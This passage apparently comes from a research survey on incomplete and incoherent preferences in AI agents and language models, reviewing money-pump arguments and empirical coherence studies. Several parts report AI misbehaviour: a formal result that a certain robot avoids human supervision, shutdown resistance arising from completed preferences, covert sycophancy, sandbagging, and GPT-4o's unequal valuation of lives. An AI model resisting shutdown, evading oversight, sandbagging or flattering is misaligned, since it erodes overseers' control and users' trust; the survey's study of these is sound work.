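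The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will in fact have complete preferences. For Thornley's purposes, an agent only needs to follow the policy, even if breaking it wouldn't be irrational. Gustafsson's precaution rule, by contrast, forbids the first swap in the simple pump even if Maya is certain that she would refuse the second. That seems stricter than avoiding losses requires.

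Thornley's policy requires an agent to remember the options it has turned down. A language model that answers each question in a separate chat has no such record, so it could follow the policy within a conversation but not across conversations.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) extends the defence to settings with chance as well as choice. Among the plans it still finds acceptable, the agent discards any that it earlier considered worse than another. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids plans that are worse by its own standards. The proofs require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

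One objection is that this kind of policy gradually completes an agent's preferences. Once Maya has given up the free orchestra job, she acts as if she preferred the law job to the orchestra job minus $100. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare hay and water placed in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way at the start. The reply is less convincing when the agent didn't know which options would come up later. For a class of such cases without chance events, Petersen proves that no completion occurs unless new options appear, and that if they do, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how far completion can go.

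### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

Even an agent that nobody can exploit might do better without gaps in its preferences. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a pizza eater who always keeps whichever topping they already have, pepperoni or mushroom. They behave like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and either can veto a trade. Wentworth argued that such a committee wastes nothing, but later changed position.

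Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and receive random offers to trade it for another. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, because John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second. If each agrees to give up his veto with the right probability, they end up with anchovy as often as before but get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both gain, and the pair may end up with a complete ranking of the pizzas.

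The vetoes cause much of the problem. Under Thornley's policy, the pair could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without agreeing on a ranking. They could also trade pepperoni for anchovy, but would then refuse to trade anchovy for mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two friends in their example look ahead when making the agreement but not when trading, and that both must expect the same offers. They suggest that a designer or a training process could supply the foresight instead. If so, training a model to perform well might fill the gaps in its preferences even if nobody intended this, and the resulting ranking would depend partly on which trades were common in training.

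Gaps in a person's preferences also complicate choices between gambles. Suppose one coin toss gives Maya the orchestra job on heads and the law job on tails. Another bet on the same toss gives her the law job plus $100 on heads and the orchestra job plus $100 on tails. The second bet gives her the same chance of each job, plus $100, so it seems she should prefer it. Yet whichever way the coin lands, she doesn't prefer the second bet's outcome to the first's. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she should still prefer the second bet because of the chances it offers. That adds a constraint on people with incomplete preferences, but it doesn't require them to fill the gaps.

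### Agents that pursue several objectives

Wang approaches the issue from the design of AI agents, many of which have to balance several objectives, such as safety, comfort and energy use in a self-driving car. One common method gives each objective a weight and adds up the scores. This always produces a ranking or an exact tie, so the agent can never treat two options as incomparable. Pareto optimisation instead keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. It would keep both of Maya's jobs, but it can also keep pairs that are equally good and pairs where the choice is obvious, such as Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake.

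Wang calls this the Identification Problem. An agent that could recognise a hard choice would still face the Resolution Problem. It could pick an option arbitrarily, but it probably couldn't form a new preference by deliberating, as people sometimes do without learning any new facts. Researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers eliminated those that were worse on every measure and left policymakers to resolve the choice among the rest.

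The Identification Problem looks solvable, and Wang suggests an ensemble as a possible remedy. For instance, an agent could hold many plausible sets of weights and prefer one option to another only if it scores higher under all of them. The agent would then prefer preventing the Holocaust to the cake, but might still not prefer a slightly better orchestra offer to the law firm's. Wang also notes that the argument about optimisers doesn't apply directly to large language models, which can consider several objectives and report that a choice is hard. Such a report may not match the model's choices.

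### Preference data without "cannot compare"

In preference optimisation, people choosing between two answers usually can't say that they find the answers incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start". Their formal argument uses a game in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but must infer it from her choices. The robot can act, do nothing, or defer to the human, who can switch it off. If she always chooses what is better for her, the robot loses nothing by deferring. If she makes mistakes and the robot is certain of what she wants, deferring only lets her mistakes affect the outcome, so it is never the best option.

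Now suppose the human makes no mistakes but has two utility functions, such as one for kindness and one for honesty. When she has to choose between options she can't compare, she gives kindness a weight $w$ and honesty a weight $1-w$, drawing $w$ afresh each time from a distribution with mean $t$. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the advantages of answer $x$ over answer $y$ in kindness and honesty. The probability that she picks $x$ is approximately

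$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t d_1 + (1-t) d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right), \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{t(1-t)}{s}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and a larger $s$ means steadier weights. If $x$ is 2 points kinder, $y$ is 2 points more honest, $t$ is 0.55 and $s$ is 99, she picks the kinder answer about 84% of the time. To the robot, she looks like someone who prefers kindness and makes a mistake in the other 16% of cases. A robot that is certain of her utilities will therefore avoid her supervision. If she can say "I can't compare these", Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to her is never a worse option.

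The result supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw about alignment in general. It assumes a fully rational human, weights that vary only a little, and a robot whose sole aim is to satisfy her preferences and that has no uncertainty about her utilities. A robot that tracks its uncertainty may still defer, even when it has learned from forced choices. And if the human also makes ordinary mistakes, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even when she can answer "can't compare". Real raters do make mistakes, so a "can't compare" button wouldn't be enough by itself. It would still preserve information that a forced choice loses, because under forced choice a rater who is torn between two answers and one who is careless can leave the same record.

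### Filling a gap and breaking a cycle

Making a cycle of strict preferences coherent requires removing at least one of them, but filling gaps doesn't always require this. Petersen cites a result by Bossert and Suzumura that preferences have a complete and transitive extension if and only if no cycle contains a strict preference. If Maya's preferences meet that condition, training could fill all her gaps without removing any existing preference.

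But filling a gap always adds something to an agent's preferences. Maya prefers the improved orchestra offer to the original and can't compare either with the law job. In any complete and transitive ranking, if the law job isn't better than the original offer, the improved offer must be better than the law job. Either way, she gains a strict preference she didn't have before. Her existing preferences don't determine which one, so the idea of a minimal repair gives little guidance.

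A developer who checks only whether a model's old preferences survived would miss this change. Forced-choice data make it even harder to see. Suppose a model picks the improved orchestra offer over the original 90% of the time, and picks the law job half the time when it is paired with either orchestra offer. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures, with equal weight on each pair, ranks the law job between the two orchestra offers. It predicts that the improved offer beats the law job 64% of the time, that the law job beats the original offer 64% of the time, and that the improved offer beats the original only 76% of the time. Training towards the fitted utilities would therefore create two new preferences and weaken the one the model already had.

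Some gaps in an agent's preferences may be worth keeping. Thornley has proposed giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they neither resist nor seek shutdown. Suppose an agent can't compare shutting down now with running for another hour, and adding a small bonus to the extra hour doesn't change this. If training completes the agent's preferences, it must come to prefer either running with the bonus to shutting down, or shutting down to running without the bonus. The first preference would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and the second would give it a reason to seek shutdown.

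## Measurements of preference coherence across models of different size

Language models' preferences contain both cycles and gaps. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure how incoherent these preferences are and whether incoherence decreases with model size. On a fixed list of outcomes, larger models give fewer contradictory answers. But when researchers alter the outcomes slightly and ask again, even the best models often give contradictory answers, and reasoning before answering seems to help more than size does.

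### Fitting a utility function to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. These form 124,750 pairs, and asking a model about all of them would take a lot of compute. The team instead started with a random selection and fitted utilities to the model's answers. It then asked mostly about pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities or had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted after each round.

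The fit treats each choice as if the language model drew one number from each outcome's bell curve of utilities and picked the outcome with the higher number. Let $d$ be the mean of $x$'s curve minus the mean of $y$'s, and let $s^2$ be the sum of the two variances. Then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If a horse has a mean of 1.0, a kayak has a mean of 0.4, and both have a standard deviation of 0.6, the model should pick the horse about 76% of the time.

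When GPT-4o answered A in both orders, averaging over the orders before the fit turned its answers into a 50–50 split. In one example, this bias toward A appeared only when the options were close in value. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and always chose the car over $1,000.

The team tested 23 models and ordered them by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Models with higher scores chose more decisively, and their fitted utilities better predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit. They also produced fewer cycles. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

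These findings may all reflect the growth in decisiveness. Suppose a model follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and juice. If you sample one answer for each pair, you get a cycle about 13% of the time. Tripling the utilities to 9, 6 and 3 keeps the ranking the same but reduces cycles to less than 0.5%. Decisive choices are also easier to predict than near-ties. Mazeika and colleagues interpret decisiveness as a form of completeness, although forcing a choice may create some of the preferences being measured.

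The utilities seem to reflect more than the wording of the prompt. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each model's utilities stayed similar across seven languages, with typos, with different option labels, and in the middle of long software logs. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When the largest models were asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. A linear formula applied to a model's internal activations also predicted the utilities, and more accurately in larger models.

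Coherent preferences can still be unpleasant. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a given country, the team fitted a utility curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, where $N$ is the quantity. It then calculated how much of one good the model would trade for another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

### Models that must do the task they choose

A model that picks the horse over the kayak doesn't have to act on its choice, but the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested had to do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, they chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. In another, the models picked which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 that mostly came from Quora. In a third, they chose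 between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. The team cut off the work on these after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know that when they chose.

The models had many preferences in common:

- They chose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative.
- They liked explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and disliked making ethical judgments and recommending products.
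- They preferred professional, scientific and technical work to real estate.
- They avoided obscene questions and favoured well-written ones.
- They almost always preferred "leisure" questions, which the team had built to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything.

The preference most clearly relevant to safety is what Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. Models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, models would choose an otherwise similar question with a more welcome answer over such a question about 86% of the time.

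Cycles were again rarer in models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's score and its cycle probability was −0.67. Six other measures of capability gave correlations from −0.64 to −0.82.

Some of these cycles came from position bias. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, its choices are random too, so a quarter of its triples will be cycles. Llama 3.3 70B came close to this on the GDPval tasks, where its odds of picking the first of two equally attractive tasks were 257 to 1. Leaving out the models with strong position biases weakened the correlation to −0.60 on the Quora questions and to −0.25 on GDPval. With only 13 models left, the GDPval correlation could easily be due to chance.

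Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, because intransitive choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Mazeika and colleagues instead treat position bias as indifference, which a utility function can represent. Using the unfiltered figures makes sense if you want to know whether someone could exploit a model, but they are a poor guide to its values, because training could remove the position bias without changing its preferences about either task.

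Reasoning also confounds the trend. The six lowest-scoring models all answered without reasoning first, while the six highest-scoring ones could all reason. The reasoning models had much smaller position biases on average, so part of the apparent effect of capability could come from reasoning before choosing.

### Ladders of graded outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a good fit on a fixed list is enough to show coherent values. They built their test on the idea that if you would rather have a week in Rome than a new bicycle, you should also prefer a week in Rome with better weather to that bicycle.

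They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. A ladder about a recession, for instance, could run from a decade-long collapse to a brief slowdown. People revised some ladders, and GPT-5.5 judged whether the rungs were in the right order. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

Each model then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, with the options in one order for half of the trials and reversed for the rest. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven rungs of a ladder beat one statement. A curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if the win rate never falls as the rungs improve:

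$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

For the six models tested both with and without reasoning, the table shows the percentage of curves that passed and the percentage with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Strictly monotone, no reasoning | Strictly monotone, reasoning | Significant trend, no reasoning | Significant trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
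| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models much more consistent by the strict test. Nano, the smallest, did better with reasoning than the standard model did without it. But the effect was small for Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 got worse, so we can't assume that reasoning helps in general.

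Size didn't predict the results. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the standard model both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent than the larger one, but they didn't test this.

### Is the strict test too strict?

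One objection is that a single small dip makes a whole curve fail. If a model prefers the fourth rung to some statement 50% of the time and the fifth rung 48% of the time, the curve fails even if the other five rungs are in order.

Ajayi and colleagues respond with two further measures. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the observed one, and its $R^2$ measures how closely the two match, with 1 for a perfect match. $R^2$ averaged 0.93. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test uses the individual choices to check whether higher rungs tend to win more often, and it found a significant trend in 77% of curves. They conclude that models respond to the quality of an outcome but fail to keep the rungs in order.

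This reply rules out that the models simply ignored the differences between rungs, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. We would expect a high $R^2$ and a low pass rate if most of the dips were small. However, most dips probably reflect a real response to the wording of a rung rather than chance, because the team used a temperature of zero, at which a model gives nearly the same answer each time. The models could also identify the better rung. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two rungs directly, it chose the better one 99% of the time.

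The strict test is also lenient in one way, because a flat curve passes. If a model prefers curing a disease to every version of a pay rise, its curve stays at zero. That preference is coherent, but it is little evidence of whether the model can rank the pay rises consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate in the study and the lowest rate of significant trends, so at least 22% of its curves passed without a detectable trend. In all six pairs in the table, reasoning made significant trends less common. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from models consistently choosing or rejecting every option on a ladder.

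Results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on ladders about life and species but only 38% on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, and that people disagree more about freedom. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the final set had only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

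### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

All of these results can hold at once. When researchers fit a utility function to a fixed list, they can give each outcome whatever number best matches the model's choices. Suppose the model picks a flat with worn furniture over a horse, and the horse over the same flat with new furniture. Utilities of 5 for the flat with worn furniture, 4.5 for the horse and 4 for the flat with new furniture fit both choices. The problem appears only when the model has to choose between the two flats and picks the one with new furniture, which completes a cycle. A random triple from a list of 500 mostly unrelated outcomes will rarely contain two versions of the same thing, so we can infer little about such cases from a cycle rate below 1%.

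Small error rates also compound on the ladders, because each curve has six steps and a dip at any of them counts as a failure. If dips at different steps were independent, GPT-5.4 could score 41.3% with dips at only 14% of steps, and Mini could score 74.3% with dips at 5%.

The two tests therefore measure different things. A fitted utility function may be good enough to predict what a model will choose from a known list. Predicting choices about outcomes that nobody has asked about yet requires the model to respond in an orderly way to changes in those outcomes, which the fit doesn't test. Ajayi and colleagues propose using their ladders as a training signal. In the flat example, though, training could restore order by making the model like the new furniture more or the worn furniture less, and the model would choose the horse in only one of those cases.

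The studies also measure scale differently. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared models by test scores, while the GPT-5.4 comparison is between sizes within one family. Newer small models can be very coherent on fixed lists. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven recent models and predicted 94.4% of left-out choices on average. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, the only one of the seven whose name gives a parameter count below 10 billion. Many of these choices were between different numbers of lives saved, which may make them easier to predict. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested choices between investments and found transitivity scores of 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B and 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. A large parameter count doesn't seem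 necessary for a good score on this kind of test, even if it once helped.

### One ordering or several

A good fit also doesn't show that a model has a single set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Suppose a single ordering plus independent noise explains the choices. Then if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. The models broke this rule far more than noise would predict, even with the prompt wording and option order fixed. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old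 woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may contain several coherent rankings and switch between them from one answer to the next. If it answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A, and a third from C, A, B, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. These preferences form a cycle, although no single ranking contains one. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking.

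If that is right, consistency training might keep one of these rankings and remove the others, or produce a compromise that matches none of them. But the rankings don't necessarily reflect values. It took nearly five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, where only one order is correct, so some of the rankings may just be different mistakes.

Results on moral choices are less favourable to the idea. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models sets of moral vignettes that varied in severity and presentation order. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices, including 10 of GPT-5.2's 12, the most of any model. The study found little evidence that models sample from several rankings.

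### Whether preferences predict behaviour

Stable answers to forced-choice questions matter more if they affect what else a model does. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether they do in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models among 72 possible donation recipients. Rankings from pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings that the models wrote out in full.

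In separate conversations, the models then advised a user on which of two recipients to support, and their advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. Such high correlations are unsurprising, because asking which recipient a user should support is very similar to asking which one the model prefers. When the team asked a less similar question, how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they liked less.

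Preferences had much less influence on how well the models worked. The team asked them reading-comprehension questions and told them that each correct answer would send money to a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when the money went to a recipient they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required web searches or hacking skills, the team found no effect, but it ran too few trials to detect a small one.

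One reason to study this is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it could. Slama and colleagues stress that they didn't measure sandbagging itself. They also minimized the models' reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could plan to act on its preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman looked for a similar effect in writing. Their seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entries written for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced entries that won 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could detect the improvement.

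*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) shows another gap between stated preferences and behaviour. The models seemed to care less about their partner's payoff and the environment when they played economic games than when they answered standard questionnaires. Making a model's questionnaire answers consistent may therefore not change how it plays the games.

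### Whether scale reveals, creates or replaces values

Suppose a small model picks honesty over flattery 55% of the time and a large one does so 95% of the time. Both may have the same preference, which the large model follows more consistently. The small model may have had no preference, since 55% is close to a coin flip, and the large one may have acquired one. Or the small model may have had a different preference, such as for short answers, that happened to favour honesty slightly, and the large model may have lost it. Coherence could rise with scale in all three cases.

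Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. However, if more capable models answer with less noise, their measured utilities could agree more even if their underlying preferences were no more similar.

Wang and colleagues found that, on the GDPval tasks, weaker models tended to agree more with other weaker models than with stronger ones. This is harder to explain by noise alone. If all the models had the same preferences and weaker ones only expressed them with more noise, weaker models should agree more with stronger models than with each other. It seems more likely that some preferences differ between weak and strong models, although we can't tell whether size or some other difference in training is responsible.

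We can't infer from a rise in coherence whether a model kept its old preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the rate at which it named its highest-utility option in open-ended questions fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. The training changed many of the model's preferences but mostly preserved its tendency to act on the preferences it had.

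Following one model through training, as some later studies do, is a better way to learn where its values come from. Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they found emergent because no training objective obviously explains them, but they had no base models for comparison. Ajayi and colleagues tested a base version of GLM-4.5, and only 10.1% of its curves passed the strict test, against 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. However, they scored the base model from its token probabilities rather than its answers. Those probabilities vary slightly from rung to rung, which makes tiny dips more likely and could account for some of the gap.

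The trend across models may also have changed since the first measurements. Mazeika and colleagues tested models from the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and some older ones. The strongest models in the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Ajayi and colleagues were from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of these studies covers the generations that developers have released since.

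## What models do when two options cannot be compared

A language model that can't compare two options still has to pick one in a forced-choice question, and over many runs it may pick each about half the time. Researchers then usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which can only represent an even split as the two options having equal value.

### From an even split to a complete ranking

Take two options, A and B, and a slightly improved version of A, called A+. Suppose a language model splits evenly between A and B, and picks A+ over A 90% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, A and B then have the same utility, and the utility of A+ is ln 9 (about 2.20) higher than both, so the language model should also pick A+ over B 90% of the time. But if the language model finds A and B incomparable, it may pick A+ over B only about half the time, just as someone torn between two job offers may still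 be torn after one employer raises its offer slightly.

Preference optimisation usually builds the same assumption into training. For each pair of answers that raters have compared, training lowers the loss

$$-\ln \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $s$ is an answer's score and $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The scores come either from a separate reward model or, in DPO, from how much training has raised the log-probability of the answer. Every answer that a model could write has such a score, so the ranking is complete however few pairs the raters saw.

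Suppose raters are torn between a blunt reply and a gentle one, and split evenly. Someone then fixes a typo in the blunt reply, and 90% of raters prefer the corrected version to the original. The loss is lowest when the two original replies have equal scores and the corrected one scores 2.20 higher. These scores imply that 90% of raters would prefer the corrected blunt reply to the gentle one, although nobody compared them. If the typo had been in the gentle reply, training would have favoured gentleness. Asking raters to compare the missing pair would help only partly, because if they split evenly again, no set of scores could fit all three results.

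A ranking of replies to one prompt doesn't imply that the model will also have a complete ranking of outcomes, such as receiving a horse or a kayak. But training that never rewards "I can't compare these" does little to encourage that answer.

### What forced answers erase

People can be undecided because they are indifferent or because they are conflicted. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe someone who judges options by several priorities at once. This person is indifferent if a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, because none of their priorities matters much in that choice. They are conflicted if it will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers, because strong priorities support opposite choices.

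Their model keeps separate totals for the evidence on each side. Suppose the evidence is 0.50 for A and 0.48 for B. With the thresholds from one set of simulations, a person is in conflict if the gap between the totals is less than a quarter of their sum. This person is in conflict, and adding 0.05 to A doesn't change that. Now suppose the evidence is 0.02 for A and nothing for B. The sum is so small that the person is indifferent. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap, which is 0.02 in both cases, so with their noise setting it predicts that A wins 55% of the time in each.

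Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model and its relatives are exactly the special case of their model in which neither conflict nor indifference can occur, and in which you can apply each priority to one decision without knowing about the others. The second condition also fails for some common values. Suppose you have to allocate two goods between two people, one of whom is your cousin, and you care mostly about equal shares and slightly about family. If someone asks you only who should get the first good, equality favours whoever won't get the second, but you don't know who that is. Equality therefore gives you no reason to prefer either person, so you pick your cousin. You do the same for the second good, so a system that learned from your answers would give your cousin both.

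To measure the error caused by forcing answers, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing which of two candidates should receive something, based on five features of each candidate. When undecided, the simulated people flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or picked the candidate most like themselves. Flanigan and Si then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

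Most of the resulting decisions were still good. On average, they lost 0.5% to 2.6% of the available utility, but the worst single decision lost 17% to 39%. Two of the three ways of breaking ties also biased the weights. People who followed their top priority when undecided appeared to care about it more than they actually did, and people who favoured candidates like themselves appeared to value their own features.

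Letting people say they were undecided made the estimated weights much more accurate. In one setting, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 when people were forced to choose, even though the forced answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Discarding the undecided answers raised the error to 0.34 because the remaining answers were a biased sample. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference improved accuracy very little.

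These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Real people might say "undecided" to save effort, and language models might say it because they learned in training to avoid controversial answers.

### A completeness score that measures obedience

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a "completeness index" for 12 models choosing between investments. For open-weight models, the index is the share of probability the model puts on the labels A and B. For closed models, it is the share of replies that contain a valid label. Ten of the 12 models scored above 0.96. The lowest score was 0.758, for Llama 3.1 70B, whose choices were perfectly transitive.

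The index measures whether a model answers with a letter as instructed, not whether it can compare the options. When the two investments were identical, nine of the 12 models put an average of more than 95% of their probability on one of the two labels. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, almost always picked the same label, and its completeness score was 1.000.

### Questions that a ranking doesn't answer

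*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether four models notice when two options can't be compared. The models were given somebody's preferences and asked questions that those preferences didn't settle.

Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and salad. They should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and salad, because they like pizza more than sushi, and burgers more than salad. But the ranking doesn't determine whether they'd prefer pizza and salad to sushi and burgers. Hosseini and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both kinds of question, using rankings of 50 items.

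On 0% to 20% of the unanswerable questions, the models said that they couldn't decide. The rate depended on the model and on whether the ranking was complete, incomplete or contained ties. On the control questions, where one bundle was better item by item, the models were right every time, except that GPT-OSS-120B scored 85% on incomplete rankings. The models could therefore read the rankings, but they failed to recognise when a ranking was not enough to answer the question.

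All four models nearly always picked the bundle containing the single best item, which here means pizza and salad. At least 80% of each model's answers to the unanswerable questions followed this rule, and the models still followed it when choosing between one highly ranked item and a bundle of many lower-ranked ones. They presented the rule as an assumption in at most 17% of responses, and counting those responses as correct raised the scores only slightly.

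Several follow-up tests make it unlikely that this was an artefact of the format:

- Describing the ranking as a person's taste in food made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 never said that it couldn't decide in 60 attempts, and GPT-OSS-120B did so about once.
- Setting the temperature to zero for the two models that allow it made no difference either.
- When the models could write and run code, they stopped making mistakes with long lists, but they wrote the same assumption into their programs and never abstained correctly on the bundles.

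The models were better at identifying missing information. When a question involved an item that the person hadn't ranked, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B identified the answer as unknown 33% to 53% of the time. An absent item is easy to spot, whereas the bundle questions require working out that complete information still doesn't give an answer.

These experiments measure how models reason about other people's preferences, and models might treat their own preferences differently. Developers have also released stronger models since. The result still matters for anyone who lets a model choose for them, because the model may fill a gap in their preferences without telling them. Hosseini and colleagues also cite a study of kidney allocation in which models failed to reproduce the indecision that people express about hard moral choices.

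Consistency training would have trouble correcting this behaviour. Choosing the bundle with the best item, with later items breaking ties, is a complete and transitive rule, so a model that always follows it never contradicts itself. Training that targets only contradictions would not change it. Some later experiments instead train models to decline when information about a cost is missing.

### Giving models a way to decline

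The simplest remedy is to add "there is not enough information to decide" to the list of answers. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with a different kind of question. They gave the models 150 statements such as "A is preferred to B", covering up to 100 items, and asked which of two items was preferred. The two could be compared only if a chain of statements connected them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with chains of length nine for the comparable pairs.

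| Model | Incomparable, open question | Incomparable, option to decline | Comparable, open question | Comparable, option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 100 | 17 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 23 | 10 |

Only Gemini benefited with no drawback. Claude went from never declining to declining on most of the questions that had an answer. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B look excellent in the first column, but they often called items incomparable because they stopped searching too early. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model recognises incomparability. Researchers need matched questions with definite answers to tell whether it does.

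When Claude wrongly gave an answer to the open question, 87% of the time it judged the items by how many others each one beat or lost to. Gemini did this in 30% of such cases, assumed the question had a typo in another 30%, and in the rest admitted that no chain existed but picked an item anyway.

Claude's answers in the two formats contradict each other, so consistency training could detect the problem. However, training Claude to give the same answer in both formats could teach it either to choose an option even when the two cannot be compared, or to decline to choose even when there is a clear answer.

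Another experiment suggests that forcing an undecided model to choose may not produce an even split. GPT-5.2 answered questions such as whether sushi is one of a person's top two foods if they rank pizza first, with sushi and burgers tied for second. When "uncertain" was an allowed answer, the model chose it 63% of the time and said "yes" the other 37%. In another version, it had to list the person's top items and then answer yes or no. It said "yes" 90% of the time, so the uncertain answers didn't divide evenly between yes and no. Writing the list may have influenced the answer, so we can't attribute the whole change to the missing option.

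Other researchers have offered neutral options when measuring models' own choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with two possible actions and let them answer "Equal" or "Depends" instead of picking one. The distinction is useful in the example of the two goods, where someone who cares about equality should say "Depends" because the right choice depends on who gets the other good. The study excluded both answers from its rankings and reported their frequency separately.

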